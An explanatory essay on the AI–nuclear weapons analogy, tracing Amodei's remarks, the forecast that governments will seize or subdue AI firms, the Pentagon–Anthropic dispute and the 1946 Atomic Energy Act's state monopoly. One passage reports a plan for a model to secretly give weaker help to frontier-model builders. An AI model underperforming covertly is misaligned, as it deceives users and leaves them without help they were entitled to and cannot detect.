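# Advanced AI, nuclear weapons, and how states respond to private firms that hold dangerous capability

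## What is being compared when AI is likened to nuclear weapons?

In public debate, scientists, politicians and the heads of AI companies often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear weapons to convey how much harm it could do, how much power it could give a country, or how strictly governments should control it. The comparison also raises a question of ownership, because nine states possess nuclear weapons and no company does, whereas private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable AI systems. Some commentators infer that no government would leave such a technology in private hands for long, while others conclude that no government should.

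Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison seems to have become the most common. It is now so widespread that two people who use it may mean quite different things.

### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium without understanding their results, which the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained. A team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie later showed that each splitting nucleus releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie published the finding in the journal *Nature*, as Boadu recounts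 in *How the First Five Nuclear Powers Built Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, so the theory was public before anyone had the material for a bomb.

Physicists call a material fissile if it can sustain such a reaction. The two that matter most for weapons are plutonium and uranium-235, a rare form (isotope) of uranium that makes up about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235: to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, and to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. The work is laborious because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant has to exploit their slight difference in weight, usually by passing uranium gas through long series of machines that each shift the proportions a little. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a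 state that wants it must run a reactor and then extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. Either route takes heavy industry and the resources of a state. Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, calls these barriers "enormous and visible" in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, starts as a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Its developer trains it on text, computer code, images and other data. In the basic form of training, a computer uses the network to predict the next word in a passage, measures the error, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Further training makes the model able to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The final values are called the model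 weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Some companies guard their weights, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

Besides data, training takes skilled researchers and a great deal of compute, meaning computing hardware and the processing it does. Developers keep buying more of it because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable as more computing power goes into them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". Chips are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border. A finished model's weights are a computer file, so copying them takes only storage and a network connection, whereas every new bomb needs a fresh supply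 of fissile material.

### Four claims under one comparison

Someone who likens AI to nuclear weapons may mean that it could kill on a similar scale, that similar institutions should govern it, that its development resembles the Manhattan Project, or that it could decide the balance of power between states. Bill Gates made the general comparison in 2019, before the current systems existed, but the specific claims spread from 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to a mass public.

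The claim that AI could kill on the scale of nuclear weapons reached a wide audience in May 2023, when hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a sentence that placed "the risk of extinction from AI" among global priorities, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security. Elon Musk went further and spoke of a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported. These comparisons concern how many people could die. They don't extend to how the deaths would happen, since a bomb kills directly, while Gibbons places the harm from AI later, when people use released models for malicious ends.

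In Amodei's version of this worry, AI might cause as many deaths as nuclear weapons because, unlike them, it is not scarce. His January essay quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued 25 years earlier that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that newer technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. Amodei writes that a disturbed loner probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague today, but he fears that an AI model could give that person the skill of a trained virologist.

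On 22 May 2023, in the same month as the extinction statement, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, their term for AI far beyond human-level systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an agency that would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a system. Projects below the threshold would be exempt from these rules. The same post also suggested a more drastic option, a project set up by major governments that many existing efforts would join. António Guterres, the UN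 secretary-general, said in June that he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the same model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which rejects it.

Altman has also suggested an AI counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. This is a different sort of proposal because its model is reactor safety, which has little to do with bombs. A person can want AI developers to hold licences, as reactor operators do, without believing that AI is a weapon.

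By 2024 some of the talk in Washington had turned from restraint to speed. In its report that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and obtain advanced AI, a reference to the secret, government-directed American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons cites both as signs of how far the framing has spread, but they differ on ownership, since the commission wanted a government programme and Wright was describing a race in which private companies do most of the building.

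Amodei's most forceful claim is about the balance of power. He calls the AI he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million such geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. He suggests that a nation three years behind the leader might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. This claim concerns what one state could do to another with AI that worked as its makers intended, so it would hold even if no AI system ever malfunctioned and no terrorist ever misused one.

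None of the four claims implies the others. Someone could expect AI to settle the rivalry between the United States and China and still think an inspection agency modeled on the IAEA would be useless. A person who fears engineered plagues could also regard a new Manhattan Project as the worst possible response.

### What Amodei said

Much of the argument about private ownership consists of holding Amodei to his own words, so it matters exactly what he has said. By one account, he recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who foresaw the bomb and warned of it.

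In January 2026 the Trump administration was easing its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Asked about this at Davos on 20 January, Amodei called the sales "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He repeated the comparison, without the qualifier "a bit", in an essay published later that month. Responding to the argument that exports help America to win by spreading American technology, he wrote that this is "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" while boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He was likening chips to weapons, and the danger he had in mind was a hostile government. He was not discussing who should own an AI company in the United States.

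The June essay mentions nuclear weapons several times. In the opening, Amodei recalls that he suspected AI would reshape all of policy, as the bomb had reshaped geopolitics. Two later passages matter more to the argument over ownership, and they differ in strength. In one, from a section on regulation, Amodei says that AI, "at least at the current stage of the exponential", most resembles cars, airplanes or drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly made. He proposes rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified third parties would test large models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable danger. He adds that "perhaps relatively soon" the most powerful systems may "look less like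 airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". If so, "we may need more aggressive regulatory measures". He does not specify these measures, and he warns against getting ahead of events.

Amodei makes the other comparison in the essay's discussion of geopolitics, without any such condition. He writes that AI is something all future strategy must take shape around, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so".

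Critics have tended to conflate the two comparisons. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian summary of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that Amodei has described the most powerful models as nuclear materials that can become weapons, omitting his "may". Daalder keeps the "may" in his paraphrase, but then bases his conclusion on AI being, in its maker's own words, comparable to a weapon of that order. This overstates what Amodei wrote about the hazard of present models, but not what he wrote about the power that AI will give to states. Amodei wrote "perhaps relatively soon", so he can hardly treat the harsher comparison as remote.

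### How scholars have used the comparison

Academic writers have worked with the analogy more patiently. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that use it. She searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for works that paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "IAEA", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up the reference lists of the works she chose. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and excluded those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendations.

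Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology. These studies look at the years around the first bomb, including Szilard's attempts to persuade fellow physicists to keep fission research secret, and the failed American plan of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control.
- International security and strategy. One proposal here adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction: rival states would deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it depended on.
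- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA recurs as a model, mostly with heavy reservations. Some authors prefer to control chips, on the logic by which non-proliferation policy controls fissile material.
- Domestic safety regulation, where the sources of ideas are reactor licensing, nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents.

Hatz's main finding is that most uses of the analogy do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings about what failed, or would fail if applied to AI. Serious people in the 1940s proposed handing nuclear technology to an international body, and that precedent makes equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. Hatz offers this finding as a reply to critics who dismiss the comparison because AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses across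 most of the economy.

The reply is good as far as it goes, but her selection of works favours it. A search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will return authors who found lessons there, and her criteria excluded pieces that attacked the analogy without a nuclear case study. None of her four areas covers whether a private firm may hold the technology, and private industry's dominance of AI appears in the review mainly as one of the differences between the two fields. A cautionary tale can teach something even when the cases differ, but a forecast that governments will treat AI companies as they treated would-be owners of nuclear technology fails unless the cases are alike in whatever led governments to act.

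### Would a state take control, or should it?

The forecast that a state *would* take control of a firm that held such power is one of two conclusions people draw from the comparison. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a similar argument in March 2026, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026). He argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson is describing how power works and does not endorse the government's conduct.

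On the normative reading, a state *should* take control, as Daalder argues. He says that societies do not let companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons because some risks are too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to market competition, and that AI's own builders say it poses such a risk. He wants governments to own and control AI as they do nuclear weapons, and suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic.

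Both readings presuppose that AI gives its holder a weapons-grade capability, meaning one that a state would treat as it treats a weapon of mass destruction. (Applied to uranium, the term means very highly enriched.) But the readings need different support. What governments have done to firms in comparable positions is evidence for or against the prediction, but it cannot settle whether they were right to do it, since a government might seize a company for bad reasons or leave alone one that it ought to restrain. The readings also depend on different parts of the analogy. Thompson argues from the balance of power that a state will not tolerate a private limit on its freedom of action, whether or not the technology is safe. Daalder argues from the scale of possible harm, and that argument would lose much of its force if AI proved powerful but easy to keep from causing catastrophe.

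## Why would a state refuse to let a private firm hold such power?

Ben Thompson made the best-known version of the forecast in "Anthropic and Alignment", an essay in his newsletter, Stratechery. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic because the company would not let it use the Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced that he would label the firm a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work. Thompson thought that anybody who took the nuclear comparison seriously should have expected this, though many commentators saw it as an abuse of power.

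### Force, law and a rival power

Thompson starts from the view that international law is a product of power. Nuclear weapons are among the few capabilities that limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran, he writes in the passage Gruber quotes, but can't bomb North Korea. Domestic law also rests on force. Thompson told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that he ultimately pays his taxes because otherwise someone with a gun will come to his house and take him to jail. A company's property rights also rest on force, so they protect it only as long as those who could override them choose not to.

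Thompson therefore concludes that the government would want to destroy a private company that built nuclear weapons. He argues that, to the extent that AI matches nuclear weapons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military. He grants that present models obviously don't match them. But if models are heading toward that level, he sees only two outcomes. Either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about the models' use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

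The contrast between Iran and North Korea also bears on when a government would act. North Korea is hard to attack because it already has the bomb, and a company with comparable power would be too. A government that reasons as Thompson does must therefore act early, while it can still defeat the company. That would explain action against a firm whose models don't yet threaten any army, though it means acting on a guess about future models. In June, after the government had ordered Anthropic to withhold its newest models from foreigners, some people thought the models were too weak to justify the order. Thompson replied in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that if this model isn't powerful enough, the next will be, or the one after that. He may be right, but no number of disappointing models could disprove a forecast in that form.

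The blogger Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, argues in the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state must have a monopoly on force to function, because a state that a private militia could defeat can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. A company could break that monopoly without matching the whole military. Smith points out that one nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop the bomb's owner from destroying a city.

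Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar prediction in 2024 on different grounds. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He considers it absurd that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and he expects a government project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to change their minds as scientists did about the bomb, first as results accumulate and then after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system helping a novice make a bioweapon.

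In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government steps in even if no company defies the Pentagon. It does so because private firms cannot keep their model weights from Chinese spies, because competition pushes them to hurry past safety problems, and because it will not leave the equivalent of a nuclear button with a chief executive. Thompson expects the government to leave a cooperative company alone, but in Aschenbrenner's forecast cooperation doesn't prevent intervention, since spies can steal from a cooperative start-up as easily as from a defiant one.

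He is vaguer about what the government would do. He says the project needn't be literal nationalisation, and that the leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily and deal with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. In a footnote he adds that companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. A large defence contract with a merged company would apparently fulfil this prediction, which makes it much weaker than the line about Uber.

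### The McBombalds Corporation

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), Erik Torenberg, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asks the reader to consider the problem as President Truman in 1945, facing an invasion of Japan with projected casualties in the millions. Truman gets a call from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in reality directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In this version, he runs the McBombalds Corporation, a privately held maker of fast food and weapons. The company has just tested an atomic bomb, has two more ready and can soon deliver others.

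Truman offers to buy both. Oppenheimer replies that his board is not comfortable with their use against cities. McBombalds would agree to a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or it could ship a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near any population centre. The company will keep its own arsenal, on which it can disable the switch. Oppenheimer assures the president that he and his colleagues are trustworthy.

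Torenberg says that the right answer isn't obvious, but it is hard to imagine that Truman would actually end the call and take no further action. Much of the story's force comes from details that Torenberg chose: the country is at war, no other firm sells the product, the restriction rules out the one use the buyer wants, and the seller keeps functioning weapons for itself. Whether the intuition applies to an AI company depends on how many of these details also apply.

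### The argument in steps

Put together, the essays yield an argument with five premises:

1. A state's laws, including those that protect a company's property, hold only while the state can enforce them.
2. A capability on the level of nuclear weapons would allow a private holder to resist the state.
3. Frontier AI has reached that level or will reach it.
4. A company that keeps the final say over such AI holds the capability independently of the state.
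5. A state that sees an independent power of this kind forming, and can still stop it, will stop it.

It follows that the state will make the company submit, take it over or destroy it.

The first premise is plausible in the extreme case where a company could defeat the police and the army. It applies less in ordinary times, when governments obey courts that command no troops, partly because investors and allies would stop trusting them if they didn't. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) noted in March that legal analysts gave Anthropic a good chance of winning its case against the Pentagon. The third premise is a factual claim about AI systems, and Thompson himself treats it as a forecast.

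The fifth matters most. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, treats it as something like a law of history, arguing that AI is coming under government authority as every dual-use technology (one with both military and civilian uses) that altered the power of states did. But "authority" can mean very little. Aschenbrenner observes that Boeing may sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners freely. A government has some authority over both businesses.

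The argument also assumes that a state will notice a private rival in time and be able to stop it, and both assumptions need defending. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to notice late. Model weights are so easy to duplicate that a government could seize a company's offices and still miss a copy. Even a government able to stop a rival may decide that the drawbacks of doing so are too great.

### Owning, using and refusing

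The fourth premise depends on what it means to keep the final say. People on both sides of the Anthropic dispute used the word "control" for quite different things. A company *owns* a capability when it holds the model weights and has the staff and computers to make the next model. It *uses* the capability when its own people decide what to do with it, such as which target to strike. It *refuses a use* when it declines to supply a customer for some purpose and leaves every other decision to the customer.

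McBombalds owns its bombs, could drop one itself, and refuses the government the use that matters, while Anthropic owned Claude and refused two uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (Deseret News, 2026), which makes the refusal sound as if it gave the company a share in military command. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) had already said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose another contractor. A week later, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) added that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decision-making.

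Amodei is right that vetoing two uses is different from claiming the power to govern. Some drug makers refuse to sell their products for executions, but that does not give them control of the prisons. Anthropic says the two exceptions had not affected any government mission, whereas the McBombalds kill switch would have stopped the only mission Truman had in mind.

But a refusal has more force when the customer needs the tool and has no other supplier, because the refusal alone can then shape what the customer does. In late February, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). It can also be hard to separate a limit on a category of use from a decision about a particular operation. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, argues that even a ban on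 targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would have had some say in such questions.

Thompson found another reason for suspicion in June. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it announced that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people building frontier language models, without telling them. The company soon dropped the secrecy and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model. Thompson took the original plan as proof that Anthropic could and would secretly alter its models to suit its own policies. A general who can plan around a refusal written into a contract would struggle to plan around an undisclosed one. On the other side, Wiblin notes that the Pentagon contract did not allow Anthropic to cut the military off suddenly, however strongly it objected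 to a use.

The reply about the veto therefore refutes the charge that Anthropic was trying to command the armed forces. It is a weaker objection to Thompson's forecast, in which the state reacts to what an owner might refuse once the models are far more powerful. On that view, the two exceptions only triggered the dispute, and the government wanted to know whether the company would give way.

### A forecast that sounds like approval

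Nilay Patel, another technology journalist, called Thompson's essay a "full-throated case for fascism". Thompson told TBPN he wished he had said in the text that he was not endorsing anything. He explained that he had meant "intolerable" to those with power, not to himself. He shares Anthropic's worry about surveillance and thought Hegseth had announced a much broader supply-chain penalty than the statute allowed. Aschenbrenner likewise says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive".

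Wiblin accepts that powerful actors may well behave as Thompson describes, but he thinks Thompson shifts from describing this behavior to telling people to accept it. Some evidence supports his reading. In Stratechery's weekly summary, Sharp and Thompson (2026) advertised the essay by calling Anthropic's concerns legitimate and its position intolerable, without saying to whom it was intolerable. Thompson also complains in the essay that nobody elected Amodei, which is an objection to his having the power and doesn't support a prediction that he will lose it. Aschenbrenner likewise follows his disclaimer with a long argument that the government project is the only sane option.

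If Thompson's forecast is right, a company that wants to survive should avoid setting conditions that the state will not accept, however good those conditions are. He suggested that Anthropic sell to the government and press Congress for a law against digital surveillance. This is advice about prudence, and a person could follow it while believing that the government had behaved disgracefully.

### Why one company?

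Wiblin's second objection is harder to answer. He says that if officials believed AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would have addressed the whole industry. They would have proposed legislation, worried about designs leaking to China and tried to keep researchers on their side. Instead, the government punished one company over a contract and offered others looser terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's collapsed, and said it held the same two red lines plus a third, against leaving high-stakes decisions to AI.

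Thompson argues that Anthropic brought the conflict on itself in a way its rivals did not. In June he wrote that the company wants the final say over its own models and thinks nobody else should build frontier models, so in effect it wants the final say over AI in general. This is an uncharitable extrapolation from a safeguard that Anthropic partly withdrew, but officials may well have believed something like it. Thompson had already told TBPN that he thought the government wanted to hurt Anthropic, because it would not let a company build a power base unless that company was subservient.

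The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks the military was right to dislike Anthropic's terms and that the rational response was to cancel the contract and say why. Threatening the company's existence as well requires another motive, and a simple calculation helps show which motives would be enough to explain it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a government intervenes in a company when the control it gains is worth more than the disruption it causes. None of the figures that follow comes from data.

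Suppose first that only one company has a powerful model, and it refuses the government certain uses worth 100 units. A takeover would recover only 80 of those units, because some of the people who understand the model would leave. It would also cause 50 units of disruption. The government would still gain a net 30 units, so it intervenes.

The nuclear analogy tends to obscure how disruptive a state takeover would be. AI developers spend so much on computing hardware, approaching a trillion dollars a year by Thompson's estimate, that they can survive only by selling to everyone, not just the government. He compares them to the chip-maker Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce sold chips to the government but would not design them for it, because he needed the largest possible market. A state that took over an AI developer would have to keep its other customers or cover the developer's costs itself.

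The government might also find that the firm lost value once seized. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, imagines how coercion would go. The staff follow the government's orders but take twice as long. Three or four crucial researchers resign within a month, investors begin to price in political risk, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. If these losses cut the recovered value from 80 to 40, the government would lose 10 by intervening, and even a sole holder would be safe from seizure.

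Now suppose five companies hold similar models and one of them refuses. The other four can supply 90 of the 100 units, so a takeover would gain the government at most 10. Disruption also falls, say to 30, because the company's customers can go elsewhere. The government would lose at least 20 by intervening, so it changes supplier. Grogan points out that a government could also use an open model, which it can run without any vendor's permission once it holds the weights. How much this helps depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

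If all five companies refuse to sell, the government again has an incentive to take one over. With nobody else to buy from, it gains 80 by taking over a single company, at a cost of 30.

All this assumes a government that wants access. A government that fears the companies as rivals would have to take over all five, because seizing one leaves four. Suppose removing the danger is worth 120 units to it. If there were only one company, a single takeover would remove the danger at a cost of 50. With five, no independent company is left to absorb the customers, so each takeover costs the full 50 and the total is 250, more than removing the danger is worth.

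| Situation | Control gained | Disruption | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole holder refuses; the state wants access | 80 | 50 | +30: takes it over |
| One of five refuses; the state wants access | 10 | 30 | −20: changes supplier |
| All five refuse; the state wants access | 80 | 30 | +50: takes over one |
| The state fears a sole holder | 120 | 50 | +70: takes it over |
| The state fears all five holders | 120 | 250 | −130: leaves them alone |

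The last result would not reassure Noah Smith, who describes a future with several such companies as rule by warlords. A government that shared his view would set the danger far above 120. If it set the danger at 300, it would take over all five companies, including any that had never refused it anything.

In February 2026 the Pentagon seems to have moved from the first row of the table to the second. Anthropic was close to being the sole holder of advanced AI capability on the military's most sensitive systems, although it had several rivals in the wider market. Once OpenAI had agreed to step in, switching was the easiest course. Hegseth did switch, though not without difficulty, since he asked Anthropic to keep working for up to six months during the transition. But neither a wish for access nor a fear of private AI power explains the attempt to punish Anthropic alone.

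A state might punish a firm to set an example. Suppose the government loses 30 units by punishing one company, but would lose the 90 units that the other four supply if they copied its refusal. If punishment prevents this, and leaving aside any later takeover, it is worthwhile when the chance that the four would otherwise have refused is greater than one in three. OpenAI's agreement suggests the lesson would have been that a supplier could keep some limits if it did not claim the final say over how the military used its weapons. As Thompson understood it, the agreement bound the Pentagon only to what was lawful and left it to make its own judgements about weapons, while OpenAI could still stop its models from carrying out digital surveillance.

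## How did nuclear weapons become a state monopoly?

Private companies have helped the United States make nuclear weapons since 1942, but none has ever owned one. The government began by hiring firms to build and run its wartime plants, under contracts that gave them no claim to the plants or the product. Congress wrote state ownership into law in 1946, when no company had a bomb or was trying to make one. Congress has since let companies own reactors, nuclear fuel and even enrichment plants, but not weapons.

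### The companies behind the Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 through a new organisation, the Manhattan Engineer District. The project needed plutonium and enriched uranium in quantities never produced before, and neither soldiers nor professors knew how to run chemical plants on that scale. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, approached DuPont, a chemical company that had long made explosives and built its own factories. On 31 October he told its officials that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

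DuPont hesitated to take the job. Its engineers reviewed the research for a week and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible only if every favourable assumption held. The company nonetheless accepted in December. According to *DuPont Company*, an official history by the Department of Energy, the government would pay all the firm's costs, own every patent from the work, and cover any losses or liabilities, while DuPont would receive a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the firm a merchant of death after the First World War, and its leaders refused to make any profit from this project.

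DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, which suited Groves. It designed, built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington State, that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. To preserve secrecy, the contract omitted or disguised the product, the site and the process. According to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, a guide to the company's papers, a separate top-secret letter explained what the terms meant.

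Running Hanford did not give DuPont control of the plant. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a replacement. The secretary of war pleaded with DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, to stay on, but Carpenter politely declined, and General Electric took over. DuPont could refuse in a way that the imaginary McBombalds Corporation could not, because the government lost only an operator and kept the plant, the plutonium and the patents. DuPont returned in 1950 to build the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which made material for the hydrogen bomb, but first demanded full responsibility for the reactors and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required them. It ran the plant until 1989 for its costs and a dollar a year. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950 that DuPont had only just received its one-dollar wartime fee, because the government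 had taken so long to close the contract.

The army divided the work of producing enriched uranium among several firms. Researchers at Columbia University studied gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers and the lighter isotope gets through slightly more easily. The M. W. Kellogg Company set up a subsidiary, Kellex, solely to design the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the J. A. Jones Construction Company built most of it. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, part of Union Carbide, ran it under a contract dated 18 January 1943, according to the local history series of Y-12 (2012), a neighbouring government plant. According to the Manhattan District's own history, the plant had a main chain of 2,892 stages and cost more than half a billion dollars. The site had its own power station, which the army believed to be the largest steam-electric plant ever built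 in a single operation. No private rival could have afforded or hidden such a factory in the 1940s. Union Carbide continued to run government nuclear sites in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio until 1984, according to Y-12 (2013).

The army also used patents to control the project, as a presidential directive had ordered. It put a clause in every contract signed after the directive that assigned inventions to the government, and it renegotiated older contracts to match. According to another volume of the Manhattan District's history, the army's patent division also traced the origin of inventions that predated the project so that the government could claim any rights it was due.

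### What Congress did in 1946

After the war, politicians, officers and scientists argued for months over how to govern atomic energy, especially whether soldiers or civilians should control it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to civilians. A new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five presidential appointees took over from the army on 1 January 1947. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) traces the idea of one agency for development, production and control to the American plan for international control, which the United Nations was then considering.

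Four parts of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the monopoly, and they covered plants, materials, weapons and knowledge.

Congress made the AEC the exclusive owner of every facility that could produce "fissionable material", the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium. The one exception was research equipment, which a private laboratory could own if the AEC judged that the equipment could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Reactors that burn uranium also make plutonium, so the rule meant that the state would own future nuclear power stations as well as bomb factories. Companies could still make parts for these facilities under licence. They could also run government plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission.

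The AEC also owned all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. A researcher who lawfully produced some with private money might keep it in the laboratory, but title passed to the AEC, which had to pay for it. To encourage research, Congress directed the AEC to distribute material widely, though never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. The Act's rules for uranium ore were looser. Private miners could own it, but once it was mined they needed a licence to transfer more than trivial amounts, and the AEC could requisition supplies if it paid for them.

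Congress banned any person from manufacturing, producing, transferring or acquiring a device that used fissionable material or atomic energy as a military weapon, unless the AEC authorised it. The AEC could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. Congress expressly exempted weapons research from the ban.

Judging by the penalties, legislators feared spies more than private bomb-makers. Building a bomb without authority, but without intending to harm the country, carried up to five years in prison, while disclosing secret data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation carried up to ten. If the offender intended to injure the United States, either crime could bring the death penalty on a jury's recommendation.

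### Secret from the start

Governments normally keep a secret by classifying a document they hold. Congress went further in 1946 by creating a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Data stayed in the category until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. The definition applied no matter who produced the information, so a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone at home would be Restricted Data as soon as it was conceived. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Later court cases raised the question of whether the Constitution allows this much control over a private person's thoughts, but did not finally settle it.

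The criminal provisions were narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. To convict someone of disclosing it, prosecutors had to show that the person intended to harm the United States or help another country, or at least had reason to believe the disclosure would do so. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress dropped the death penalty for the offence in 1969 and raised the top fine for intentional disclosure from $20,000 to $100,000 in 1999.

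The rules on Restricted Data also determined which companies could learn about nuclear technology. A contractor had to agree in writing not to let any employee see such data until the FBI had investigated them and the AEC had approved access. The category included data on power generation, so an electricity company outside the programme could not learn enough to judge whether a reactor was worth building.

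### Patents and payment

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, in exchange for publishing it. For atomic weapons, this could have let private owners block the government's work and made secret designs public. Congress therefore barred patents on any invention useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones. If an invention also had other uses, its patent remained valid but gave no rights over the two restricted uses. Anyone who made a relevant invention had to describe it fully to the AEC, normally within 60 days, unless they had already done so in a patent application.

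The House of Representatives disliked this treatment of property. At one stage it substituted its own patent clauses, which protected patent holders and included no procedure for keeping weapons inventions secret. It also voted for the death penalty for people who disclosed Restricted Data without authority.

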